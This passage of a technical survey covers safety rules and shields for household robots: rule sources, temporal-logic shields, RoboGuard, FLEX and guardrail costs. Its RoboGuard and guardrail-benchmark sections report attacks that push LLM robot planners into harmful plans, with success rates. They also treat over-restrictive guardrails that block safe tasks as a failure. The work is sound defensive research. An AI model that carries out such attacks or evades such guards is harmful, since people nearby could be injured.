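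Rules can come from five sources, which differ mainly in who has to think of the hazard:

| Source | Example of a rule | Who has to think of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and standards | Never lift more than 20 kg | An engineer, before the robot goes on sale |
| The household | Keep coffee away from my laptop | Somebody who lives there |
| General principles | "Harm nobody" becomes "don't drive to the wet stairs" | A language model, once the robot has mapped the scene |
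| Recorded behaviour | Stay half a metre away from people | Whoever chooses the recordings and what to measure in them |
| Law | Stay out of a restricted room without permission | A legislator |

### What designers can write in advance

Industrial standards already cover many physical hazards. ISO 10218-1 deals with industrial robots in general, and ISO/TS 15066 gives guidance on limiting the force of robots that work beside people. Jindal and colleagues used such standards as a guide for a list of constraints on the robot itself. One example is a two-armed robot that can carry 10 kilograms per arm, must use both arms for anything heavier and can't lift more than 20 kilograms. The last part is easy to write as a formula:

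G(weight(x) > 20 → ¬lift(x))

This rule is valid in every home because it concerns the machine. Applying it is harder, because the robot has to judge the weight of an object it has never lifted. When the researchers gave models from September 2025 an image and constraints like this one, and asked them to point at suitable objects, the models broke the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A force sensor in the robot's wrist could measure the weight at the start of a lift, but facts about the household, such as who is allergic to nuts, cannot come from a standard.

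### Learning more from a correction

The people who live in a home know such things, but they rarely think of them until something goes wrong. FLEX, a system from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), tries to learn as much as possible from each correction. The robot gives every possible path τ a score, θ · Φ(τ), where Φ is a list of features, such as the distance to a laptop, and θ contains their weights. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model (GPT-4o) edits the list in three steps:

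1. **Add:** If no feature covers the complaint, the model writes code for a new one, here the distance to the laptop.
2. **Generalize:** The model infers the purpose, protecting electronics, and extends the feature to phones and other devices.
3. **Mask:** The model removes features that it considers irrelevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

According to the news site Infobae, the whole process takes about five seconds.

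The researchers scored each learned behaviour from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best). In seven grid-world tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while a method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve volunteers then typed corrections for a simulated arm that carried coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX better than the add-only method at understanding their intent. But the researchers had fixed the preferences beforehand, so the study didn't test whether FLEX can learn what a volunteer personally wants. The researchers acknowledge that the method handles widely held preferences well but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones.

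FLEX is not a shield, because its features affect only the score, much like a reward penalty. An engineer could turn the generalised feature into a hard rule:

G(carrying(coffee) → distance(electronics) ≥ 0.3)

But a coffee machine is also an electronic device, so this rule would forbid the robot from taking a full cup out of it. A slightly overbroad generalisation lowers a score by a few points, but in a shield it makes a task impossible. The household should therefore confirm a generalised rule before the shield enforces it. The mask step also shouldn't apply to safety rules, for the same reason LogicGuard shouldn't delete them.

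### RoboGuard: from general principles to rules for a scene

A language model can also look for hazards that nobody in the household has mentioned. RoboGuard, the system that Ravichandran and colleagues built around their semantic graph, works as follows:

1. Before the robot starts work, a designer enters general rules in English and a description of the robot's commands. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
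2. As the robot moves, it updates the graph, which also records which regions connect and from where the robot can reach each object.
3. A separate language model receives the rules and the graph but never the user's instructions, so a malicious instruction can't influence it. It reasons through the rules one at a time and writes LTL formulas for this particular scene.
4. As in the Safety Chip, a program joins the formulas into one, φ_safe, and converts it into an automaton.
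5. The program runs the automaton on the commands in the planner's proposed plan. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan.
6. Otherwise, the program rejects the plan and returns φ_safe as the specification that the robot must follow instead.

If the graph shows wet stairs in region 4, the model might output G ¬goto(region_4), and the plan "go to region 3, then region 4" would fail the check. A robot that stands still satisfies this formula, so the fallback may be to do nothing. Ravichandran and colleagues describe RoboGuard as following the proposed plan as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm accepts or rejects the plan as a whole. The robot therefore wouldn't make the harmless trip to region 3 either.

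They prove that this last stage always returns something that satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. But the guarantee covers only what the model wrote into the formula. If the model overlooks the stairs, a plan that sends the robot down them can still satisfy φ_safe. With the Safety Chip, an expert approves each formula beforehand, but that is hardly possible here because the formulas change whenever the robot discovers something new.

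The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation with 70 harmful instructions, which covered seven kinds of harm, on three types of map. GPT-4o served as both the planner and the separate model. The table shows how often the robot would have carried out an unsafe plan:

| Condition | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, no attack | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Planner under attack, weaker attack | 82.3% | 0.9% |
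| Planner under attack, stronger attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Planner under attack, attacker adapts to RoboGuard | not measured | 2.5–5.2% |

The abstract's claim of a drop from over 92% to below 3% therefore holds against attackers who prepare without access to RoboGuard, but not against the strongest attackers. On a real Jackal, a small wheeled robot, the unguarded planner under attack complied with all 35 harmful instructions, and RoboGuard stopped every one. Even if these 35 trials were independent, they would be compatible with a true failure rate of 8% for RoboGuard.

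RoboGuard also let through all the safe tasks, which involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, but none of them required the robot to bring something to a person. In the earlier test on the real robot, the new rule kept it from driving to the person's location at all, so the rule would work poorly for a robot that serves drinks.

Because the automaton enforces whatever formula it receives, the remaining failures occurred when the model wrote no suitable rule. Some of these cases involved complicated timing, and others required the model to recognize, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, leaving out written reasoning raised the share of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%.

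The principles themselves can come from data. Sermanet and colleagues had a model write rules from altered photographs and hospital reports, then asked a model whether given instructions violated them. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected an instruction to leave the kitchen unattended with the stove on, citing a general rule about fire and electrical hazards, and proposed turning the stove off first. With the best set of generated rules, the model's judgements matched the benchmark's labels 84.3% of the time. This approach uses no automaton, so the model can overlook or misapply a rule.

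### How many hazards do models recognise?

Jindal and colleagues asked models to pick the most likely injury in a written scenario from four options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy. Predicting whether an action would make the situation safer or more dangerous was harder, and the best score was 74%. Accuracy in recognising risks was 27% lower on short videos than on text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, which puts their video accuracy somewhere between 50% and 75%. Smaller models, which could run on the robot itself, mostly did even worse.

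In a home with 50 hazards, a model with these scores would miss about 4 from written descriptions and 13 to 25 from video. Newer models may miss fewer, but a robot putting away groceries may miss more, because it has no multiple-choice question about injuries to hint that a hazard is present. RoboGuard's model reads a text graph, which is easier than interpreting video, but this helps only if the graph contains the relevant detail, such as a pan's temperature.

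*IS-Bench* (2025) comes closer to real use, because its agents have to notice risks while they carry out tasks in simulated homes. Even the most advanced agents did not notice risks consistently, and this was the main obstacle to safety. Reasoning about safety made the agents safer but less successful at their tasks. The simulated homes contain no people who move around and create new hazards.

Speed is another obstacle. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect a robot's unsafe actions as they unfold, since a correct warning is of little use after the harm is done. In the videos of Jindal and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent the injury was accurate to within half a second in 56% of cases.

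### Mining rules from recorded behaviour

Recordings of robots that behaved well contain rules that nobody had to write down. Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, extract such rules from recordings of people steering robots along pavements. The difficulty is that every recording shows acceptable behaviour, so a program has no bad examples to learn from. The researchers therefore make altered copies in which the robot speeds or crowds somebody, for instance. An evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes changes to formulas, then looks for the signal-temporal-logic formula Φ that maximises

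E₊[ρ(Φ)] − λ₁ · E₋[max(0, ρ(Φ))] − λ₂ · complexity(Φ),

where ρ is the formula's margin, E₊ the average over the original recordings, E₋ the average over the altered ones, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The best formula keeps a wide margin on the originals, fails on the altered copies and stays short. The result joins 17 "always" rules, including

G(clearance ≥ 0.48)

G(people_nearby ≥ 3 ∨ clearance ≥ 0.6)

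The robot must always keep at least 48 centimetres away from obstacles and people, and at least 60 centimetres when fewer than three people are nearby. Few designers would think to allow a shorter distance in a crowd.

The researchers then used the formula to filter the actions of two navigation policies in simulated buildings with people. If the predicted next five steps violated the formula and somebody was close, the filter replaced the policy's action with the one that had the best margin. This cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 38.1% to 18.5% for one policy and from 30.1% to 5.2% for the other, with almost no change in how often they reached their goal.

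The formula was less effective at detecting danger. It flagged only 52% of 1,696 recorded contacts with people, and also 22% of the stretches without contact. Its coverage depends on the altered copies. When the researchers left out all the copies with the wrong crowd density, the search lost 96% of the detection that those copies had contributed. Somebody therefore still has to think of each type of bad behaviour, though not the exact threshold. All 17 rules concern movement, so they don't account for a robot carrying hot oil, which may need to stay further from people than the 48 centimetres that may be fine for an empty-handed one.

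With the mined formula active, a simulated Jackal completed four of five missions among walking people without a collision. The researchers also ran their planning system on a real Jackal in an office, but there a simple clearance monitor triggered the new plans instead of the mined formula. The real robot stayed at least 97.5 centimetres from everyone, but this is little evidence about the mined rules.

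### Encoding law with its exceptions

Law can supply rules that don't follow from physics or good manners. Cognizant AI Lab's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which must do more than avoid collisions to obey traffic law. Laws also have exceptions, which are awkward to express in LTL. The rule "stay out of the bathroom unless somebody inside calls for help" can still be written simply as G(in_bathroom → help_called), but every further exception requires rewriting the formula.

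The Legislated Planner, which Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, describe, uses defeasible deontic logic instead. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override a weaker one. In the bathroom example, the encoding would be:

r₁: robot ⇒ obligatory ¬in_bathroom

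r₂: help_called ⇒ permitted in_bathroom

r₂ > r₁

The last line gives the exception priority. A legislator can add another exception as a new rule without touching the old ones.

The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells. They invented a law that put the middle cell off limits until the cube had visited a checkpoint without breaking the rule. A neural network predicted the result of each possible push, and the planner discarded pushes that would lead to an illegal position. Over 400 runs, the cube stayed out of illegal cells 64.7% of the time, compared with about 11% without the law. However, the arm reached its goal in 66.2% of runs, compared with nearly all without the law. The arm did respond to the exception, as the cube entered the middle cell on 53.5% of possible occasions when this was permitted and 7.4% when it was forbidden.

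Most of the violations came from errors in perception and prediction. Using exact positions from the simulator raised compliance to 93%. Treating the cube as 4 centimetres larger on each side raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%. The errors also caused needless corrections. A rule requiring the arm to move the cube out of the middle cell took effect 129 times, but the cube wasn't in that cell for 68 of those.

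The law's wording was also ambiguous. "Not in the middle cell" could refer to the cube's centre or to any part of it, and to its whole path or only to where it comes to rest. Rescoring the same runs under these readings gave compliance rates between 65.5% and 97.8%. A household that bans the robot from the nursery would likewise have to decide whether reaching an arm through the door counts as entering.

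### Which hazards fit a temporal formula?

Many hazards that these sources bring up are easy to express once somebody has thought of them. The real difficulty is often the information that the formula needs:

| Hazard | Possible rule | What the robot must know |
|---|---|---|
| Soft toy on a hot stove | G ¬(on(toy, stove) ∧ stove_hot) | The stove's temperature |
| Spilling a glass of wine | G(holding(glass) → tilt ≤ 20°) | The glass's angle |
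| Nut allergy | G(allergic(guest) → ¬serve(nuts, guest)) | The guest's allergies and the recipe |
| Wet floor left behind | G(stop → ¬floor_wet) | Whether the floor is wet |
| Child with a pill in his mouth | G(pill_in_mouth → X alert_adult) | What the child has in his mouth |
| Handing a hammer to an attacker | None without a label for intent | What the person means to do |

*IS-Bench* contains 388 risks, each with a condition that a program can check. *EMBGuard* (2026) explains that some of these conditions must hold before an action, and others only once the task is over. Both kinds can be written as formulas, like the rules for the stove and the wet floor. But this doesn't show that most household hazards can be, because a benchmark built on checkable conditions leaves out hazards that nobody could formalise.

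Hazards that depend on a person's purpose are among the hardest to write rules for. A robot handing someone a hammer executes the same sequence of commands whether the person wants to hang a picture or hurt someone. An engineer could add the proposition `intends_harm(person)`, but the labelling function would still have to determine what the person intends.

Some privacy rules fail for a different reason. Suppose a visitor at the door must not be able to tell from the robot's behaviour whether the owner is at home. The robot breaks this rule by behaving differently when the owner is away, so detecting a violation requires comparing two traces. An LTL formula is true or false of one trace at a time, so it can't express this comparison. The household can replace the rule with a stricter one that LTL can express, such as requiring the robot to always give visitors the same answer.

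For hazards that depend on judgement, a robot can ask a person. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic in July. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether an agent that controls a robot requests human help when an instruction or a scene is unclear. It also tests whether the agent refuses tasks that violate its constraints, triggers a protective stop when somebody comes too close, and withholds tasks that the robot probably can't do.

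## What happens when the rules leave no safe action?

Rules meant to keep a robot safe can also leave it stuck. This happens in four ways:

| Failure | Household case |
|---|---|
| Over-restriction: the shield forbids an action that is in fact safe | The robot may never light the stove, because the model lets the knob stick for ever |
| Deadlock: the robot reaches a state with no allowed action | The robot is holding a hot pan, and bags cover both heatproof mats |
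| Livelock: the robot keeps every rule but never finishes | The robot may not enter the hall while somebody is there, and somebody always is |
| Unrealizable rules: no strategy can keep them all | The robot must cook regularly with a knob that may stick for ever |

Over-restriction and livelock are easy to overlook because the robot never breaks a rule.

*Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) distinguishes unsatisfiable rules, which a robot can't keep no matter what happens around it, from rules that are merely unrealizable, which events around it could stop it from keeping. If a robot must patrol two rooms with no door between them, its rules are unsatisfiable. If there is a door but somebody may close it, the rules are unrealizable. In both cases the robot fails through either deadlock or livelock.

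### A knob that can stick for ever

In the earlier kitchen game, the knob could fail at most twice in a row, and the robot needed 6 units of charge before it could light the stove. If the knob can fail up to k times in a row, the robot needs k + 4 units. It uses one to turn the stove on, k for the failed attempts, one for the attempt that works and one to reach the charger, and it must arrive with one left. A robot with a 20-unit battery can therefore cook if k is at most 16.

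If the engineer sets no limit on how many times the knob can stick, no battery is large enough and the shield always blocks "turn on". The shield is computed in advance, so it does this even if the real knob has never stuck more than once. Assuming that the knob always works eventually doesn't help, because the battery may go flat first.

The safety rules are still realizable, since a robot that never cooks follows them all. They become unrealizable only when the household adds a rule that the robot must cook again and again. Before the robot enters a home, an engineer can check whether the rules are too restrictive by adding the robot's everyday tasks as goals and testing whether a strategy still exists.

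### Why stopping isn't always safe

A shield computed from the winning region can't deadlock while its abstraction holds, because every winning position has an action that leads to another winning position. A monitor can leave the robot with no safe action, as it did when it let the robot take out the hot pan with too little time to reach the second mat.

A shield can also run into trouble when the world departs from its model. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a pump in a mine as an example:

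G(high_water → X pump)

G(methane → X ¬pump)

The pump must run when the water is high, but it must be off when there is methane, because it could ignite the gas. The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, either choice breaks a rule.

The obvious response is to stop the robot, as the Safety Chip of Yang and colleagues does when a planner can't revise its plan. Stopping can also be unsafe, since a robot that freezes while holding a hot pan may drop it when its gripper overheats.

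*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. If the agent goes to the front porch for a package and a monitor halts it after eight minutes, it will break the rule two minutes later by standing still. Wang and Wei suggest that it instead go back to the kitchen, switch the stove off remotely or ask a person for help. A shield's model should therefore treat standing still as an action and include what happens while the agent waits, such as a pan heating up or a battery draining.

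### Which rules are in conflict?

When no strategy exists, somebody has to find out why. Raman and Kress-Gazit look for a minimal core, a set of rules that no strategy can keep together but that becomes achievable if any one of them is removed. In their example, a robot has four rules:

1. Start at the left end of the building with the camera on.
2. Don't be in region 5 while sensing a person.
3. Always keep the camera on.
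4. Keep visiting the goal at the right end.

The only way to the goal leads through region 5. If the robot always senses a person, it can move around the rooms on the left forever without breaking a safety rule, but it never reaches the goal. An earlier tool identified the goal as the problem but also highlighted all the safety rules, including the irrelevant one about the camera.

One way to find a core is to remove the rules one at a time and test after each removal whether a strategy exists, which takes only ten tests for ten rules. Without rule 3 there is still no strategy, so rule 3 stays out. Without rule 2 the robot can walk through region 5, so rule 2 goes back in. Rule 4 also goes back in, because without it the robot has no goal that it could fail to reach. The starting position goes back in too, because a robot that started at the goal could stay there.

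The result is minimal, but it isn't necessarily the smallest conflict. If one conflict in a list involves two rules and another involves five, this procedure may find either.

The core shows which rules conflict but not what would have to happen for the robot to fail. A program can show this by computing a counterstrategy, a finite-state machine that sets sensor values within the model's assumptions so that the robot can't succeed. Here the counterstrategy keeps the person sensor on for ever. People in the household can easily judge whether that could really happen.

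*Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that uses counterstrategies to generate questions for the user. The program translates an instruction into LTL and checks whether a strategy exists. If none does, it first adds what the robot can currently see. If that isn't enough, it uses the counterstrategy to derive an assumption that would rule out the failure, and asks the user to confirm it. For the robot in the building, the question might be "Will region 5 be free of people from time to time?" The program repeats this until a strategy exists or the user has rejected every suggestion.

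The researchers demonstrated the method on two tabletop tasks, sorting and stacking cubes, with 60 instructions. Users don't need to know logic or the robot's abilities to judge whether a proposed assumption is true. However, the program proposes only assumptions that something will keep recurring. It could suggest that the knob will keep working from time to time, which doesn't solve the battery problem, but it couldn't suggest that the knob fails at most twice in a row. If the user wrongly accepts an assumption, the proof relies on a false assumption.

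### Repairing the rules while the robot runs

Georgescu and colleagues automate the repair for a learning agent. A program watches for observations that contradict the model's assumptions. When it finds one, it pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. If a strategy still exists, it keeps all the rules. Otherwise it weakens the rules as well and computes a new shield. In the mine, the rule about high water becomes

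G((high_water ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).

They prove that the repaired rules are realizable and that the agent has an allowed action in its current state.

The rules become unrealizable again if they also require that high water always eventually clears, because methane could stay forever. The researchers therefore assume that there will always be another two consecutive steps without methane, which is long enough to clear the water. Similarly, if a household robot needs five steps to cross the hall, the assumption must be that the hall will stay empty for five steps, not just that it will sometimes be empty for a moment.

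The researchers trained agents in a simulated mine that matched the model, then tested them in one where methane and high water could coincide. A run counted as successful if it kept the repaired rules:

| Controller | Average reward in the changed mine | Runs that kept the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learner with a fixed shield for both original rules | −747 | 0% |
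| Learner with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

The adaptive shield earned nearly as much reward as the fixed one. But the 100% figure is for the weaker rules, which no longer require the pump to run when there is both water and methane.

In a second test, on the submarine game Seaquest, once oxygen fell to a certain level, it ran out twice as fast as the model assumed. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and dropped some of the goals of reaching divers at certain depths. The agent with the adaptive shield followed the oxygen rule in every test run and earned 59 points on average, compared with 20 and 22 for two learners that treated safety as a constraint during training. An agent with a shield built in advance from the correct oxygen model earned 76.

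The researchers note that the repair can be slow for long lists of rules. Pausing during the repair is a problem for a physical robot, which might be holding a hot pan. The robot needs a safe way to pause, or a decision made in advance about which rule to break.

### Breaking the least important rule

Minimum-violation planning is a systematic way to make that decision. An engineer ranks the rules and chooses how to measure how badly each is broken, and the planner looks for the course of action with the least serious violations.

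Suppose bags cover both heatproof mats and the robot has three rules for hot pans, in order of importance. It must keep them at least 0.8 metres above the floor, out of a toddler's reach. It must set them down within a time limit. And it must put them only on heatproof surfaces. It has three options:

| Option | Metres too low | Steps late | Surfaces damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the pan on a low stone hearth | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
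| Hold the pan until somebody clears a mat | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Put the pan on the wooden counter | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A lexicographic planner compares the options by the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break ties. It rejects the hearth because of the toddler, then rejects waiting, and so burns the counter. A planner that adds up the three numbers would choose the hearth, because its total, 0.6, is the smallest. If the engineer had measured height in centimetres, the hearth's total would be 60 and this planner would choose the counter. Somebody would have to choose weights to correct for this.

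*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) builds the ranking of the rules into a single optimisation problem and uses a measure of violation that combines space and time. Signal temporal logic suits this because its margins already measure how far a rule is from being satisfied. An LTL formula is only true or false, so planners that use LTL need a separate measure of violation.

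A strict ranking can also lead to odd choices. If a free heatproof shelf were just one centimetre too low, the robot would still burn the counter. An engineer can reduce this problem by ignoring very small violations of the higher-ranked rules.

### What each remedy gives up

An engineer can also loosen the risk limit, add a fallback controller, or have the robot ask for help or refuse the task. Every option gives up part of the original guarantee:

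| Remedy | Kitchen example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Add an assumption | The knob fails at most twice in a row | Protection if the assumption is false |
| Rank the rules | Put the pan on the wooden counter | The lower-ranked rules |
| Loosen the risk limit | Accept a 0.1% risk when lighting the stove | Certainty |
| Use a fallback controller | Cut the stove's power remotely | The task, and safety if the fallback fails |
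| Ask a person | "Could you clear a mat?" | Time and independence |
| Refuse the task | Leave the pan in the oven | The task |

When no safe action exists, Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements if possible. For the sticking knob, this means replacing "may fail any number of times" with a probability and accepting a small risk each time the robot cooks. They also describe shields that relax the limit as the agent becomes more proficient. That makes sense for risks the agent can learn to control, but practice doesn't make a knob less likely to stick.

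A fallback can let the task continue. *RoboSafe* (2025) has a vision-language model derive time limits from an instruction, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on. If the agent is about to miss one, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan. This disrupts the task less than blocking the agent, but the model may omit a limit or set the wrong one.

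Asking a person is safe only if the robot can wait for the answer, and refusing works only before the robot has taken a step it can't undo. For example, a robot that refuses to continue after taking a pan out of the oven is left holding a hot pan. Before taking such a step, a robot should therefore check whether it can finish the task.

### Shields that also protect progress

None of these remedies makes the robot finish a task it keeps postponing. The shields of Georgescu and colleagues keep the agent out of states from which it can no longer achieve its goals, but they don't make it pursue those goals. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that does make the agent pursue its goals. It corrects a finished policy that picks actions at random, each with a certain probability.

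The shield uses a strategy template, which an algorithm computes from the rule and a map of the possible moves. The template puts three kinds of conditions on actions:

- **Unsafe actions:** the robot must never take them.
- **Co-live actions:** the robot may take them only finitely often. If it must eventually stay at its charger for good, leaving the charger is such an action.
- **Live groups:** if the robot keeps returning to the states where these actions are available, it must also keep taking at least one of them.

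Suppose a robot earns points for tidying the living room but must also keep visiting the laundry room. In the hall, its policy chooses the living room with probability 0.8 and the laundry room with probability 0.2. "Go to the laundry room" forms a live group. The shield counts the visits to the hall since the robot last went there and changes the probability μ(a) of each action a as follows:

- 0 if a is unsafe
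- μ(a) − γ · count if a is co-live, where the count is how often the robot has taken it
- μ(a) + γ · count if a belongs to a live group

It leaves other actions unchanged and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Then it removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ and rescales again. The enforcement parameter γ sets how quickly the pressure grows. With θ = 0.1, the laundry room's probability develops like this:

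| Visits to the hall since the last trip to the laundry room | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 47% | 87% |
| 7 | 53% | 100% |
| 70 | 100% | 100% |

The threshold makes a very likely visit to the laundry room certain. After 7 missed visits with γ = 1, the living room's probability has fallen to 0.1, so the shield removes that option. The count returns to zero once the robot has gone to the laundry room.

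Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded robot satisfies the rule if it starts in the winning region and the map is correct. They need to know which moves are possible but not how likely each result is. Depending on the version, the guarantee covers every possible run or holds with probability 1. They also prove that γ and θ can be set to make the loss of average reward as small as desired when the rule is to keep visiting certain places and the robot can get from anywhere to anywhere else.

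A low γ achieves this by making the visits rare, which is fine for laundry but dangerous for charging. The researchers suggest raising γ when the battery is low. But a rule that the robot must eventually charge doesn't stop the battery from running out first, so charging also needs a safety rule that sets a minimum battery level.

They tested the method on 383 random grids, from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells. A robot that had learned to collect rewards in one region also had to keep visiting another. They compared the shield, over 100,000 steps per grid, with a simple method that adds random moves to the policy, which also reaches the required region eventually, but mostly by accident. The shielded robot visited that region much more often for a similar average reward. Raising γ increased the visits and lowered the reward, and both effects were stronger when the two regions were far apart.

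The researchers couldn't obtain the software for the most similar existing shields, so they compared their method only with random moves. In a second demonstration, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely but not necessarily on its pad, and the shield guided it to the pad. The researchers published recordings of this demonstration but no success rates.

The shield can also take on new goals while the robot is running, as long as the robot can still achieve all the goals together from its current state. If an action becomes permanently unavailable, say because a motor has failed, the program marks it as unsafe and adjusts the template.

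### How many tasks do shields and guardrails cost?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report very different losses. They use different tasks and checks, so the rows in this table are comparable only within the same study. The rows about guardrails on safe tasks come from *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) and include Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and *EMBGuard*, which specialises in physical hazards.

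| Check | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, before planning, text only | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| *EMBGuard*, on the plan, with camera image | 61.9% | 50.7% |
| *EMBGuard*, on the plan, text only | 61.9% | 45.2% |
| SafeDec's hard mask, staying in chosen rooms | 81–81.5% | 67.5–76.5% |
| Legislated Planner, simulated arm | Nearly all | 66.2% |
| LogicGuard, household tasks | 47% | 72% |

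*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* attributes most of the loss on safe tasks to false alarms. *EMBGuard* had a false-alarm rate of 26.8% when it checked the text of the plan, compared with 2.7% for Llama Guard when it ran before planning. Plans probably cause more false alarms because verbs such as "cut" look riskier out of context. Adding the camera image lowered *EMBGuard*'s rate to 18.1%, but the researchers attribute this partly to a weaker safety signal, which also lets more attacks through. A low false-alarm rate is therefore evidence of a good guardrail only if the guardrail also catches dangerous tasks.

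The response to an alarm also affects both safety and task completion. In Wang and Wei's household tests, a monitor that reprompted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. The strictest version, which halted the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion further.

Delay is another drawback. *RoboSafe* reports nearly unchanged task performance, but it was the slowest guardrail in the later benchmark, with a latency ratio of 20.4, compared with 15.1 for RoboGuard. A delay this long may be acceptable before the robot opens a cupboard, but not while it is carrying something hot.

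LogicGuard's rules in the test by Gokhale and colleagues were meant to help the planner finish, so the gain in the last row doesn't show that safety rules leave performance intact. Wrong rules can also reduce performance, as the Safety Chip's lower success rate with unchecked formulas showed.

Ordinary safe tasks are a weak test of over-restriction, because a guardrail can allow them and still block anything that looks like a forbidden task. Few of these studies report separate results for harmless tasks that resemble forbidden ones. *EMBGuard* comes close by pairing the same everyday action, such as pulling a drawer open, with both a benign scene and a risky one, but this tests how well the guardrail judges risk, not whether a robot then finishes the task. Grover's test on a real arm included only 15 harmless alternatives. The Safety Chip's tasks were all achievable under their rules, but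 the researchers didn't choose them to resemble forbidden ones.

*RoboSafe* gives a good example of the cases such a test needs. Turning on a microwave is dangerous if there is a metal fork inside but harmless if there is only food. A robot that refuses in both cases avoids the hazard but can't heat food.
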